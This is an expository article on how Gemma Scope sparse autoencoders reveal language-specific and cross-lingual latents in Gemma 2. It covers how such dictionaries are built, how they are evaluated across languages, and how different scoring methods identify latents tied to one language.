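# Language-specific and cross-lingual features in Gemma 2's sparse dictionaries

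## Gemma 2, sparse autoencoders and the Gemma Scope release

Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open language models that Google DeepMind released in 2024. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Each entry is called a latent. Some latents are active on French text and almost inactive on everything else, while others are active on the same content in French, Thai and English. Researchers have used both kinds to study how one model handles many languages. Their results matter for AI safety because Gemma 2's developers tuned its behaviour on English data, and people use such models in many other languages.

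### Gemma 2

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, named for their approximate parameter counts: 2B, 9B and 27B. Each size has a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in raw text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer requests. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the 27B model was trained on 13 trillion tokens of "primarily-English" data, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 2B on 2 trillion, and the team did not aim for state-of-the-art multilingual ability. Instruction tuning used English-only prompts and responses, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on English-only preferences. Google's *Model Page* (2024) lists the output as English-language text.

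The models can nonetheless read and write many other languages. Their vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens comes from Google's Gemini models and was designed for many languages. The training corpus is also so large that even a small share of it is a lot of text. If one percent of the 2B model's training data were in other languages, that would be 20 billion tokens.

Gemma 2 has 26 layers in the 2B model, 42 in the 9B and 46 in the 27B. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is 2,304 numbers long in the 2B model. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through this vector, so changing it at layer 12 can affect every later layer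 and the model's output.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Language models rarely have a neuron dedicated to French. Most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% absence it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Packing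 in more features this way causes interference, since a feature that is present also looks like the faint presence of its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. Real models have far more dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

Languages seem well suited to superposition. Few passages contain both French and Thai, so a model could store the two grammars in overlapping directions with little interference. This is an inference from the toy model, however, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would generalise to real networks. Superposition also doesn't guarantee that a network represents every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model with all features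 equally important, describes a regime in which the directions overlap but the network still fails to represent some features.

There is also no particular reason to expect the 2,304 individual numbers in a residual stream vector to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random invertible transformation to the vector, undo it in the weights that read the vector, and have an identical model with different coordinates. Interpreting the vector therefore requires a way to find the meaningful directions.

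### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples. Write $x$ for an activation, here the residual stream at one layer for one token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the dictionary by two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

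The encoder computes one score per latent. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above that latent's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero; the result is the latent's activation. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed vector, the latent's decoder direction, and adds the resulting vectors to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. There are many more latents than numbers in $x$, but only a few are active on any one token.

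A made-up case with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be (3.0, 5.2, 1.7), and let the dictionary have four latents, A to D, each with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the encoder gives them scores of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1.1. Only A and B clear the threshold. If A's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the decoder's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, the reconstruction is

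$$5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.0,\ 5.2,\ 1.6).$$

It differs from the original by 0.1 in the last number. The middle number, 5.2, is the sum of 4.0 from A and 1.2 from B, which nobody could tell from the number alone.

Training adjusts the matrices, constant terms and thresholds to keep down a loss with two parts:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which is 0.01 in the example. The right-hand term multiplies $\lambda$ by the number of active latents, which is two in the example. The dictionary's L0 is the average number of active latents over many tokens. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents, which are easier to interpret, but a less accurate reconstruction. For a given training method and dictionary size, improving either sparsity or accuracy usually worsens the other.

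The threshold is meant to reduce this trade-off. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that a latent's score is often slightly positive even when the thing it detects is absent, like the 0.3 for latent C. The older activation function, ReLU, removes only negative scores, so it would have counted C as active. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would remove C, but it would also lower A to 4.5 and B to 1.5, making the reconstruction too small. JumpReLU removes C and leaves A and B unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity, its reconstructions were at least as faithful as those of the two rival designs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested.

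The dictionary is trained without labels. People or other language models later give latents names, such as "the French latent", by inspecting the text on which each one is active. Lieberum and colleagues use *latent* for the learned entry and *feature* for the concept that the language model is supposed to represent, because how well the two match remains an open question. Many later papers call both features.

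### What Gemma Scope contains

Training dictionaries for a whole model is expensive, and before 2024 most work on larger models covered a single layer. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope*, with more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. The main release covers every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting the versions at different sparsity levels.

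| Model | Length of residual stream | Where the dictionaries sit | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 2,304 | attention output, MLP output and residual stream at all 26 layers | 16,384 or 65,536; up to about a million at a few layers |
| 9B base | 3,584 | the same three places at all 42 layers | 16,384 or 131,072; up to about a million at a few layers |
| 27B base | 4,608 | residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 |
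| 9B instruction-tuned | 3,584 | residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 or 131,072 |

Each dictionary was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of mostly English text, so it may not fit other languages as well. The weights are free to download, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts a demo that shows examples of the text that activates a given latent. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a successor, released in December 2025, that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, both base and instruction-tuned.

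### Separate machinery, shared machinery, and three claims about a latent

Earlier research on other models gave mixed evidence on whether a model like Gemma 2 would process each language separately, use the same components for every language, or do some of both. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which removing certain neurons badly hurt performance in some languages, which suggests separate components. It also reviews attempts to read predictions from a model's middle layers, in which Meta's Llama 2 seemed to use English as an internal language, which suggests a shared core. Deng and colleagues have limited trust in both methods, because superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret and the predictions read from middle layers contain large errors. *Sparse Autoencoders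 Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) favours a mixed account, in which the early layers turn text into a language-independent representation, the middle layers process it, and the late layers turn the result back into a particular language.

Sparse dictionaries give a finer unit for testing such accounts, but it is easy to claim too much for a latent. A "French latent" is usually one that is active on French text and quiet on other text. This describes which inputs activate the latent, but the rest of the model may not use it at all. To show that the latent *affects* French, one has to intervene, for instance by removing its direction from the residual stream, and see whether the model gets worse at French. To show that it affects *only* French, one has to repeat the intervention on Spanish, Thai and the other languages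 and find little or no change.

Gemma 2 provides direct evidence that a latent's activations are a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of the 2B and 9B models and scored each one in two ways. The input score measures how far the tokens that activate the latent match the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the rank and probability of those promoted tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it heavily, the model just repeated "school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences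 about hair. Input scores were generally high in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. Because these scores depend on a short list of tokens, they may undervalue a latent that has a small effect on many tokens across a whole language. Still, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing latents for steering by activation statistics alone is suboptimal.

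Removing the direction of a latent that is active only on French can also affect other languages, because latent directions can overlap. Suppose latent A from the earlier example is active only on French and latent B only on Spanish. On a Spanish token, A is inactive and B, at strength 2, contributes (0, 1.2, 1.6). Removing everything along A's direction changes B's contribution to roughly (−0.58, 0.43, 1.6), so the intervention alters Spanish even though A was never active on it. One has to measure how much harm this does in a real model.

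The same caution applies to latents that are active in many languages. A latent that is active in both English and Korean may be part of a mechanism the two languages share, but its effect in Korean could be weaker than in English, or different.

### Parallel text, loss and language identification

If the French sample is about cooking and the Thai sample is about football, a latent for food will look like a latent for French. Researchers avoid this with parallel text, meaning the same sentences in several languages, and the standard source is a family of translation benchmarks called FLORES. For *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) had professionals translate 3,001 English sentences into 101 languages. A later version, FLORES-200, reached 200 languages, and the current one is called FLORES+. Deng and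 colleagues use a ten-language subset. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,000 sentence pairs per language from Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences.

FLORES is convenient but has known faults. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had one native speaker for each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of the development set. The Japanese checker passed 34 of the 50 and found critical errors in four. The Japanese translations were also consistently in the polite register, although the English came from written sources such as Wikinews, which would normally be in a neutral register in Japanese. A latent that looks specific to Japanese on FLORES could therefore be partly a latent for polite Japanese. The sentences also contain many proper names, which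 often look alike in languages that share a script, so some apparent sharing between those languages may come from the names.

To test whether an intervention damages a model's performance in a language, researchers measure cross-entropy loss on text in that language. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss over a text, measured in nats, is lower when the model predicts better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A rise in loss of 0.5 nats always multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 nats takes perplexity from 7.4 to 12.2. The probability of the correct next token falls to about 61% of its former value, on a geometric average. Losses in two languages are hard to compare directly because the tokenizer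 may split the same sentence into more tokens in one language than in the other. It is safer to compare the loss before and after an intervention within each language.

Loss measures how well the model predicts existing text. When researchers try to change the language the model writes in, they need to know the language of its output, which they identify with automatic classifiers. Chou and colleagues use fastText, a popular text classifier, while Deng and colleagues use a different language identification model. Such classifiers are better at some languages than at others. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 100 for Thai, 98.6 for Japanese and 82.0 for Indonesian on FLORES-200. The Indonesian score was lower because about 30% of the sentences the classifier labelled Indonesian were in another language. A language label also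 doesn't measure quality, and one Thai word repeated fifty times may still count as Thai. Chou and colleagues therefore also check whether the steered text keeps the original meaning, using LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages.

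## Choosing a dictionary and checking it on languages other than English

Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 dictionaries, so anyone searching for language latents must first choose which to use. The dictionaries differ in the site they read from, layer, width (the number of latents), L0, and whether they come from the base or instruction-tuned model. Deng, Chou, Andrylie and their respective colleagues chose different dictionaries, as did two other groups. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) compared how strongly latents respond to the same phrases in ten languages. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that start a translation.

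| Study | Gemma 2 model | Site | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2B and 9B | residual stream | not given |
| Chou and colleagues | 2B and 9B | residual stream | 16,384 |
| Andrylie and colleagues | 2B and 9B | MLP output | about 65,000 (2B) or 131,000 (9B) |
| Sin and colleagues | 2B | residual stream | 16,384 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2B instruction-tuned | residual stream | about 16,000 |

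### Site, width, L0 and layer

Deng and colleagues chose the residual stream because they consider it more interpretable. Andrylie and colleagues chose the MLP output because earlier neuron studies had found language-specific information there. A residual-stream dictionary describes everything the model has accumulated up to a given layer, so the same French signal can appear in successive layers. An MLP dictionary describes only what one MLP adds, so counts of "French latents per layer" from the two sites measure different things.

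Reconstruction errors also consistently raised the model's cross-entropy loss more in the residual stream than at the other two sites. Lieberum and colleagues measured this increase, called delta loss, by replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Their explanation is that one MLP's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output changes the whole vector little.

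Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0, but their latents tend to be narrower. A general latent in a dictionary of 16,384 may split into several specialised ones in a dictionary of 131,072. A single latent for French might become one for French function words, one for French legal prose and so on, and a search for latents that are active on most French text would then find fewer of them, although the language model hasn't changed. For anyone who wants to test this, the release includes matched dictionaries in six widths, from 16,384 to about 524,000, at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B. (Layers count from zero.)

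For L0, Deng and colleagues took the second-smallest value available at each layer. The dictionaries that Sin and colleagues used have L0 values from 59 to 141. A low L0 may exclude weak signals. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on Gemma 3, where a low-L0 dictionary gave them only four candidate latents, about a tenth as many as a high-L0 one. That was a preliminary test on a different model, but it is a reason to try a second L0 before concluding that a latent doesn't exist. The exact dictionary also matters for replication, since latent 5717 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 5717 in another of the same width and layer.

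As for the layer, most of these studies simply searched all of them.

### What mostly English training text does to a dictionary

Gemma Scope's mostly English training text affects which patterns get a latent. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training assigns them to the patterns where they reduce the average loss most. Suppose a latent for some Thai pattern would cut the loss by 10 whenever the pattern occurs, but the pattern occurs on one training token in 100,000. That latent would reduce the average loss by 0.0001 per token. A latent for an English pattern that occurs on one token in 1,000 and cuts the loss by only 1 each time would reduce the average by 0.001, ten times as much, so the English pattern gets the latent.

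The Thai pattern may then have no latent. It may share one with related patterns, so that an apparent Thai latent actually represents several Asian scripts. Or it may stay in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The language model still has the pattern and can use it in all three cases. A researcher who studies only the latents would wrongly conclude that Gemma 2 has no such representation, or that it treats Thai and Khmer alike.

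Gemma Scope's own evaluation gives some evidence that the dictionaries work less well outside English. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on separate parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. The dictionaries did best on a set of very formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual corpus of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the training data was mostly English. Europarl is limited evidence, though, because it covers only European languages, its score pools them all, and parliamentary speech is an unusual kind of text in any language. It doesn't directly test Thai, Korean or Hindi, where the dictionaries could well do worse.

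### Weaker activations in lower-resource languages

Sin and colleagues tested whether language affects the latents themselves, using all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected English phrases that activate it at 80% or more of its maximum and cut each phrase to a seven-token window. They then machine-translated the phrases into nine other languages, for about six million phrases in all. They classed English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian as high-resource languages, and Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi as medium-to-low-resource.

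The same latents were less active on the lower-resource languages at every layer. The gap between the groups was 18.1% at layer 0, peaked at 26.3% at layer 6 and was 19.9% at the last layer. Sin and colleagues define the gap as a percentage of the high-resource group's activation, but judging by their averages for single languages, the unit appears to be percentage points of the English level. The four high-resource languages other than English average about 44% of the English activation, and the five lower-resource languages about 21%. The difference of 23 points is close to the mean of the published gaps, while the relative gap would be roughly 50%.

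Part of the shortfall against English comes from the method. The phrases were chosen because they activated the latent strongly in English, so almost any translation would score lower. If they had been chosen for high activation in Malayalam, English would probably have scored lower instead. Seven-token fragments are also hard to translate, and machine translation is likely to be worse for Malayalam than for Spanish, as Sin and colleagues acknowledge.

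It is harder to tell whether the gap comes from Gemma 2 or from the dictionary. Sin and colleagues think the model itself represents these languages poorly, citing correlations of −0.93 to −0.95 across languages between the gap and accuracy on three benchmarks. But they also found that the raw residual-stream activations for a phrase and its translation were similar, with a cosine mostly above 0.7 in the intermediate layers, and that large differences appeared only in the latents. A dictionary fitted to English would produce this pattern. The benchmark correlations don't settle the question either, because a language that is rare in the model's training data is probably also rare in the dictionary's, which would lower both accuracy and activation.

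They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the model. The training objective pulled activations in the other languages towards the English ones while holding the English ones near their original values. At layer 20 this raised activations by between 43% (Italian) and 94% (Marathi), with more than 90% of the English activation retained. Accuracy barely followed. The abstract speaks of "modest but consistent improvements", but the Malayalam results are mixed:

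| Benchmark, in Malayalam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 29.4% | 27.0% |

Guessing gives about 25% on all three tests. The ARC-Challenge gain, measured on 2,497 questions, is small enough to be noise. The two losses are less likely to be noise because they come from larger tests. Making latents more active in Malayalam did not improve the model's performance in the language, which suggests that low activation is at most a symptom of whatever limits the model there.

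### Training dictionaries on multilingual text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), by a group at Saarland University and other German institutions, argues for training dictionaries on other languages as well as English. According to the group, frequent English patterns dominate an English-only dictionary, while latents for rarer, language-specific patterns are weak or collapse entirely. Steering vectors built from such latents would then be unreliable because they would also affect English patterns.

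The group tested the idea on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, it trained one set of dictionaries on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from 21 languages and another on English Wikipedia alone, keeping everything else the same. It selected 2.1 billion tokens for each set, but the stated training length of 30,000 steps, at 4,096 tokens per step, comes to only about 123 million tokens per dictionary. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's dictionaries of the same width on 4 billion tokens.

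In the main test, the model translated from English with the prompt in one language while being steered towards another. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's outputs that were in the intended language, followed by their COMET score, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Layer | 21 languages | English only | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 / 4.1 | 0.02 / 4.1 | 74.4 / 49.6 |
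| 14 | 54.4 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 61.8 |
| 23 | 24.3 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 44.2 |
| 32 | 17.1 / 47.4 | 13.2 / 46.7 | 30.4 / 52.0 |

At layer 14, the best layer for translation quality, multilingual training added 2.2 points of language accuracy and 0.4 points of COMET over English-only training. The multilingual dictionaries led Gemma Scope there by much more, about 9 points of language accuracy and 12 of COMET, but the English-only dictionaries had most of that lead too. Something other than the languages in the training text must account for that shared lead, perhaps the use of Wikipedia or some detail of the training. At the other three layers shown, though, Gemma Scope had higher language accuracy. In a smaller test on summaries, it also beat both the multilingual and the English-only dictionaries at layer 14 on language accuracy and similarity of meaning. For Gemma 2,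 then, the evidence for multilingual dictionaries is a small gain in a controlled comparison. The test measures only steering, so it doesn't show whether these dictionaries contain more or cleaner latents for particular languages.

The same work proposes a method for choosing the layer in advance. For each language, the method subtracts the mean activation on the other languages from the mean activation on that language. It then correlates these difference vectors across languages and computes the share of the correlation matrix's variance that lies along its largest component. This share is high at layers where the languages have much in common and low where they are easy to tell apart. The method picks the layers where the share crosses one half, which are 14 and 23 in Gemma 2 9B. Layer 14 did well for translation. The case for layer 23 is less convincing, since Gemma Scope's dictionaries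 gave better translations at layer 32 and the comparison covered only five layers.

A dictionary trained mostly on English can still contain latents that work across languages. Nguyen and colleagues found one in an ordinary Gemma Scope dictionary that affects translation in 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language. This shows that the dictionary captures some multilingual structure, but not how much it misses, so failing to find a feature there would still be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

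### Base-model dictionaries on the instruction-tuned models

People mostly chat with the instruction-tuned models, but researchers studying those models have to use dictionaries trained on the base models, except at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B. Nguyen and colleagues do this for the 2B, and *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) applies Gemma Scope to all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned 9B.

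Lieberum and colleagues tested this by having the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructing its activations with dictionaries made for the base model and with dictionaries made for the instruction-tuned model. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the instruction-tuned ones, but they left a noticeably larger fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that instruction tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

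If so, a latent for French should carry over well. A pattern that arose during instruction tuning, such as one involved in refusing a request, could be missing from the base dictionary without much effect on the loss. The dictionaries made for the instruction-tuned model may not fully solve this, because Google DeepMind trained them on the same mostly English documents, wrapped in chat formatting, rather than on real conversations. Lieberum and colleagues also did not break the comparison down by language, so it is unknown how well base dictionaries transfer in Thai or Arabic.

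Damage from substituting the base dictionary's reconstruction is also better measured on the model's responses than on users' prompts. On prompts, the substitution sometimes *lowered* the loss. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning trains the model to write responses but doesn't train it to stay good at predicting what users type.

### Checks to run first

A few measurements on parallel text, such as FLORES, show whether a dictionary is usable in a given language before anyone interprets its latents.

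Delta loss, measured separately in each language, is a good first check. Because the tokenizer splits languages differently, it helps to sum the rise in loss over whole sentences as well as average it per token. A rise of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2.5 nats over a 25-token English sentence, but 6 nats over a 60-token translation. A much larger rise in Thai than in English means that more of what the model uses for Thai lies outside the latents. This matters even for interventions that leave the reconstruction error in place, as those of Chou and colleagues do, because changing the latents does not change what is in the error. The fraction of variance unexplained is more informative when the baseline is each language's own average activation, because with an average pooled over all languages, a dictionary can score well just by encoding which language the text is in.

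The next check is the number of active latents per token. The L0 in a dictionary's name is an average over mostly English text, and JumpReLU lets the number vary. If far fewer latents are active in Hindi than in English and delta loss is high, the dictionary is probably missing Hindi patterns. If far more are active, it may be reconstructing unfamiliar activations from many loosely related latents, and single latents will be hard to interpret. The comparison should exclude the marker that opens each text, as Google DeepMind did in training, and use tokens at similar positions, since reconstruction error rises steeply over the first few tokens.

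The final check is the number of tokens per word, because it affects a latent's mean activation. If a latent fires once per word at strength 10, its mean activation is 10 when every word is one token but 2.5 when every word takes four, though it responds to each word just as strongly. Taking the latent's maximum over each word avoids this. Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so for them the number of tokens per translated sentence is easier to compare.

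## Finding the latents tied to one language

A Gemma Scope dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, and probably only a few of them are tied to any one language. To find them, researchers run text through the model, record when each latent is active, and rank or filter the latents by a score. Four groups have published such scores. Some measure how strongly a latent is active and others how often, and each compares the target language with a different baseline. As a result, a latent that ranks first for Spanish on one score can fail on another.

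### Comparing mean activations

Deng and colleagues take the first 100 FLORES sentences in each of ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic. For each latent, they compute the mean activation in the target language and subtract the average of its means in the other nine. For latent $s$ and language $L$, the score $\nu$ is

$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{x \in D_L} f_s(x), \qquad \nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I$$

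Here $D_L$ is the set of residual-stream vectors from text in language $L$, one per token, $f_s(x)$ is the latent's activation on vector $x$, and $K$ is the number of languages. At each layer, they rank all latents by $\nu$ and treat the top ones as specific to $L$. They set no minimum score, so every language gets a top latent even if no latent is specific to it.

This score can make a latent shared by several languages look specific to one. Suppose there are only three languages, and a latent has a mean activation of 30 in Spanish, 20 in Portuguese and 1 in Japanese. Portuguese and Japanese average 10.5, so the latent's Spanish score is 19.5. A latent with a mean of 19.5 in Spanish and zero in the other two would get the same score, but only that latent is specific to Spanish. Adding unrelated languages makes the problem worse. If we add seven languages in which the shared latent has a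 mean of zero, the latent hasn't changed, but the average of the other nine languages falls to 2.3 and its Spanish score rises to 27.7.

Something similar happens in Gemma 2 2B, where Deng and colleagues found that the second-ranked French latent at layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 was also one of the top two Spanish latents. With ten languages, if a latent is equally active in French and Spanish and silent in the other eight, sharing lowers its score by only a ninth. Subtracting the highest of the other means, instead of their average, would expose such latents. The invented latent would score 10 for Spanish, and the one equally active in French and Spanish would score zero for both.

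Chou and colleagues compare each language with English alone. They use 1,000 pairs of English sentences and translations for each of Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, and compute

$$\Delta_s = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{TL}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{TL}}} \bar f_s(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|X_{\text{EN}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{EN}}} \bar f_s(x)$$

where $X_{\text{TL}}$ and $X_{\text{EN}}$ are the sentences in the target language and in English, and $\bar f_s(x)$ is the latent's activation averaged over the tokens of sentence $x$. In a second version, they use only the activation on the sentence's last token. Either way, they keep the three latents with the largest absolute differences at each layer.

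This score can't distinguish a latent for Spanish from one for Romance languages, or from one that is active on anything other than English. If the invented latent were inactive on English, it would score 30 for Spanish and 20 for Portuguese, and might come near the top of both lists. That may matter little for Chou and colleagues' purpose, which was to make the model continue an English prompt in another language.

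The last-token version has one advantage over averaging. Most sentences end in punctuation, and English, French and Spanish use the same full stop. If a latent is active on the full stop of a French sentence but not on that of its English translation, it must be responding to the preceding text. Chinese and Japanese use a different full stop, so a latent could score well for those languages just by detecting that character. In the steering experiments, latents chosen at the last token did consistently better than those chosen by averaging.

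### Comparing how often a latent is active

Andrylie and colleagues measure how often a latent is active and leave out how strongly. They call the method SAE-LAPE, after "language activation probability entropy", an earlier technique for finding language-specific neurons. For each of $n$ languages (15 in their study), they compute $P_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the latent is active. They then divide each $P_k$ by the sum over all languages, which gives shares $P'_k$ that add up to one, and take the entropy of those shares:

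$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} P'_k \ln P'_k$$

The entropy is zero for a latent active in only one language and highest, at $\ln n$, for a latent equally frequent in all $n$ languages. Another invented latent is active on 60% of Spanish tokens, 5% of Portuguese tokens and 5% of Japanese tokens. Dividing these rates by their sum, 0.70, gives shares of 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. The entropy is 0.51, compared with a maximum of $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

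Entropy alone would let in many latents of no interest, because dividing by the sum hides how rare a latent is. One that is active on 0.6%, 0.05% and 0.05% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.51, but it might respond to a single Spanish word. The neuron method deals with this by ignoring activation probabilities below the 95th percentile. For dictionary latents the 95th percentile is only 0.0007, since most latents are silent on nearly every token, so that cutoff would exclude almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues therefore apply three filters of their own:

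- The latent is active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language.
- It is active somewhere in at least 98% of the examples in that language.
- No other language reaches half of the latent's highest activation probability.

The half-maximum filter catches some cross-language sharing that the mean-difference score misses. For example, a latent active on 60% of Spanish tokens and 40% of Portuguese tokens fails the filter no matter how many unrelated languages are in the comparison.

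The filter is much less strict about moderate activity across many languages. A latent that is active on 60% of English tokens and 29% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would pass as English-specific, even though its entropy would be 2.68 and the maximum is 2.71. A milder case got through in Llama 3.2 1B, the Meta model on which Andrylie and colleagues did most of their analysis. One of its English-specific latents has an entropy of 1.90, the same as a latent spread evenly over six or seven languages. Anyone using the method would benefit from setting an upper limit on entropy too.

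A latent can also be active most often in one language but most strongly in another. In the same Llama model, the method classed one latent as Turkish because it is active mainly in the Turkish text, but its strongest activations are on verb endings in Romance languages. A score based on mean activation would give those strong activations more weight.

The texts also differ somewhat between languages. The samples for all 15 languages include FLORES+ sentences, but the English sample adds examples from the XNLI and PAWS-X datasets, while the Korean sample adds only PAWS-X. XNLI contains a lot of transcribed conversation, so a latent for casual speech could appear specific to the languages that have XNLI text. The 98% filter should remove most such latents, since they would not activate on many FLORES+ sentences.

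### Using random tokens as the comparison

Parallel text is easy to get for French but harder for languages outside the standard benchmarks. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) propose a method that needs text in only one language. They noticed that many of the latents most active on a given language respond to things all languages have, such as punctuation and whitespace. They reasoned that strings of random tokens would also activate these latents, so they could replace text in other languages.

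The method starts with a set of sentences in the target language, 100 by default. For each sentence, Wong and colleagues generate a random sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, leaving out special tokens and control characters. They run both sets through the model and the dictionary. For each latent $s$, they compute $\rho_s^{\text{lang}}$, the share of real sentences in which the latent is active on at least one token, and $\rho_s^{\text{rand}}$, the same share for the random sequences. The language-specific latents are those that reach a threshold $\tau$ on the sentences but not on the random sequences:

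$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{s : \rho_s^{\text{lang}} \geq \tau\} \setminus \{s : \rho_s^{\text{rand}} \geq \tau\}$$

The default threshold in the analysis is 1, so a latent has to be active in every sentence. It only has to be inactive in one random sequence, but this condition ruled out nearly all the remaining latents in Llama 3.1 8B, because they were active in every random sequence too. Usually fewer than five per language were left. This number stabilized at around 100 sentences and was also stable for thresholds of 0.8 and above.

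Wong and colleagues then checked these latents on text in English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. For each language except English, the most active latent was strongly active on that language and nearly inactive on the other four. Removing a language's top two latents at each layer raised the loss substantially only in that language.

They also built steering vectors by adding up the decoder directions of the selected latents, each weighted by its mean activation. They tested these on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, with prompts that asked for a translation from English without naming the target language. They scored each method by multiplying the share of outputs in the intended language by BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a reference. The new vectors had the highest average score across twelve target languages and three datasets.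 They outscored even the methods that use parallel text, though they led the strongest of these by at most 2.7 points.

The method's main weakness is that it never compares the target language with its relatives. A latent that responds to both Spanish and Portuguese would be active in every Spanish sentence and inactive in many sequences of random tokens, so the method would count it as specific to Spanish. The check on five languages could not have revealed such a latent, because no two of the five are as close as Spanish and Portuguese. Random tokens also lack grammar and meaning in any language, so a latent for coherent text in general could pass the filter. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar contrast, between sentences and strings of non-words, to find the parts of a model that respond to language in general.

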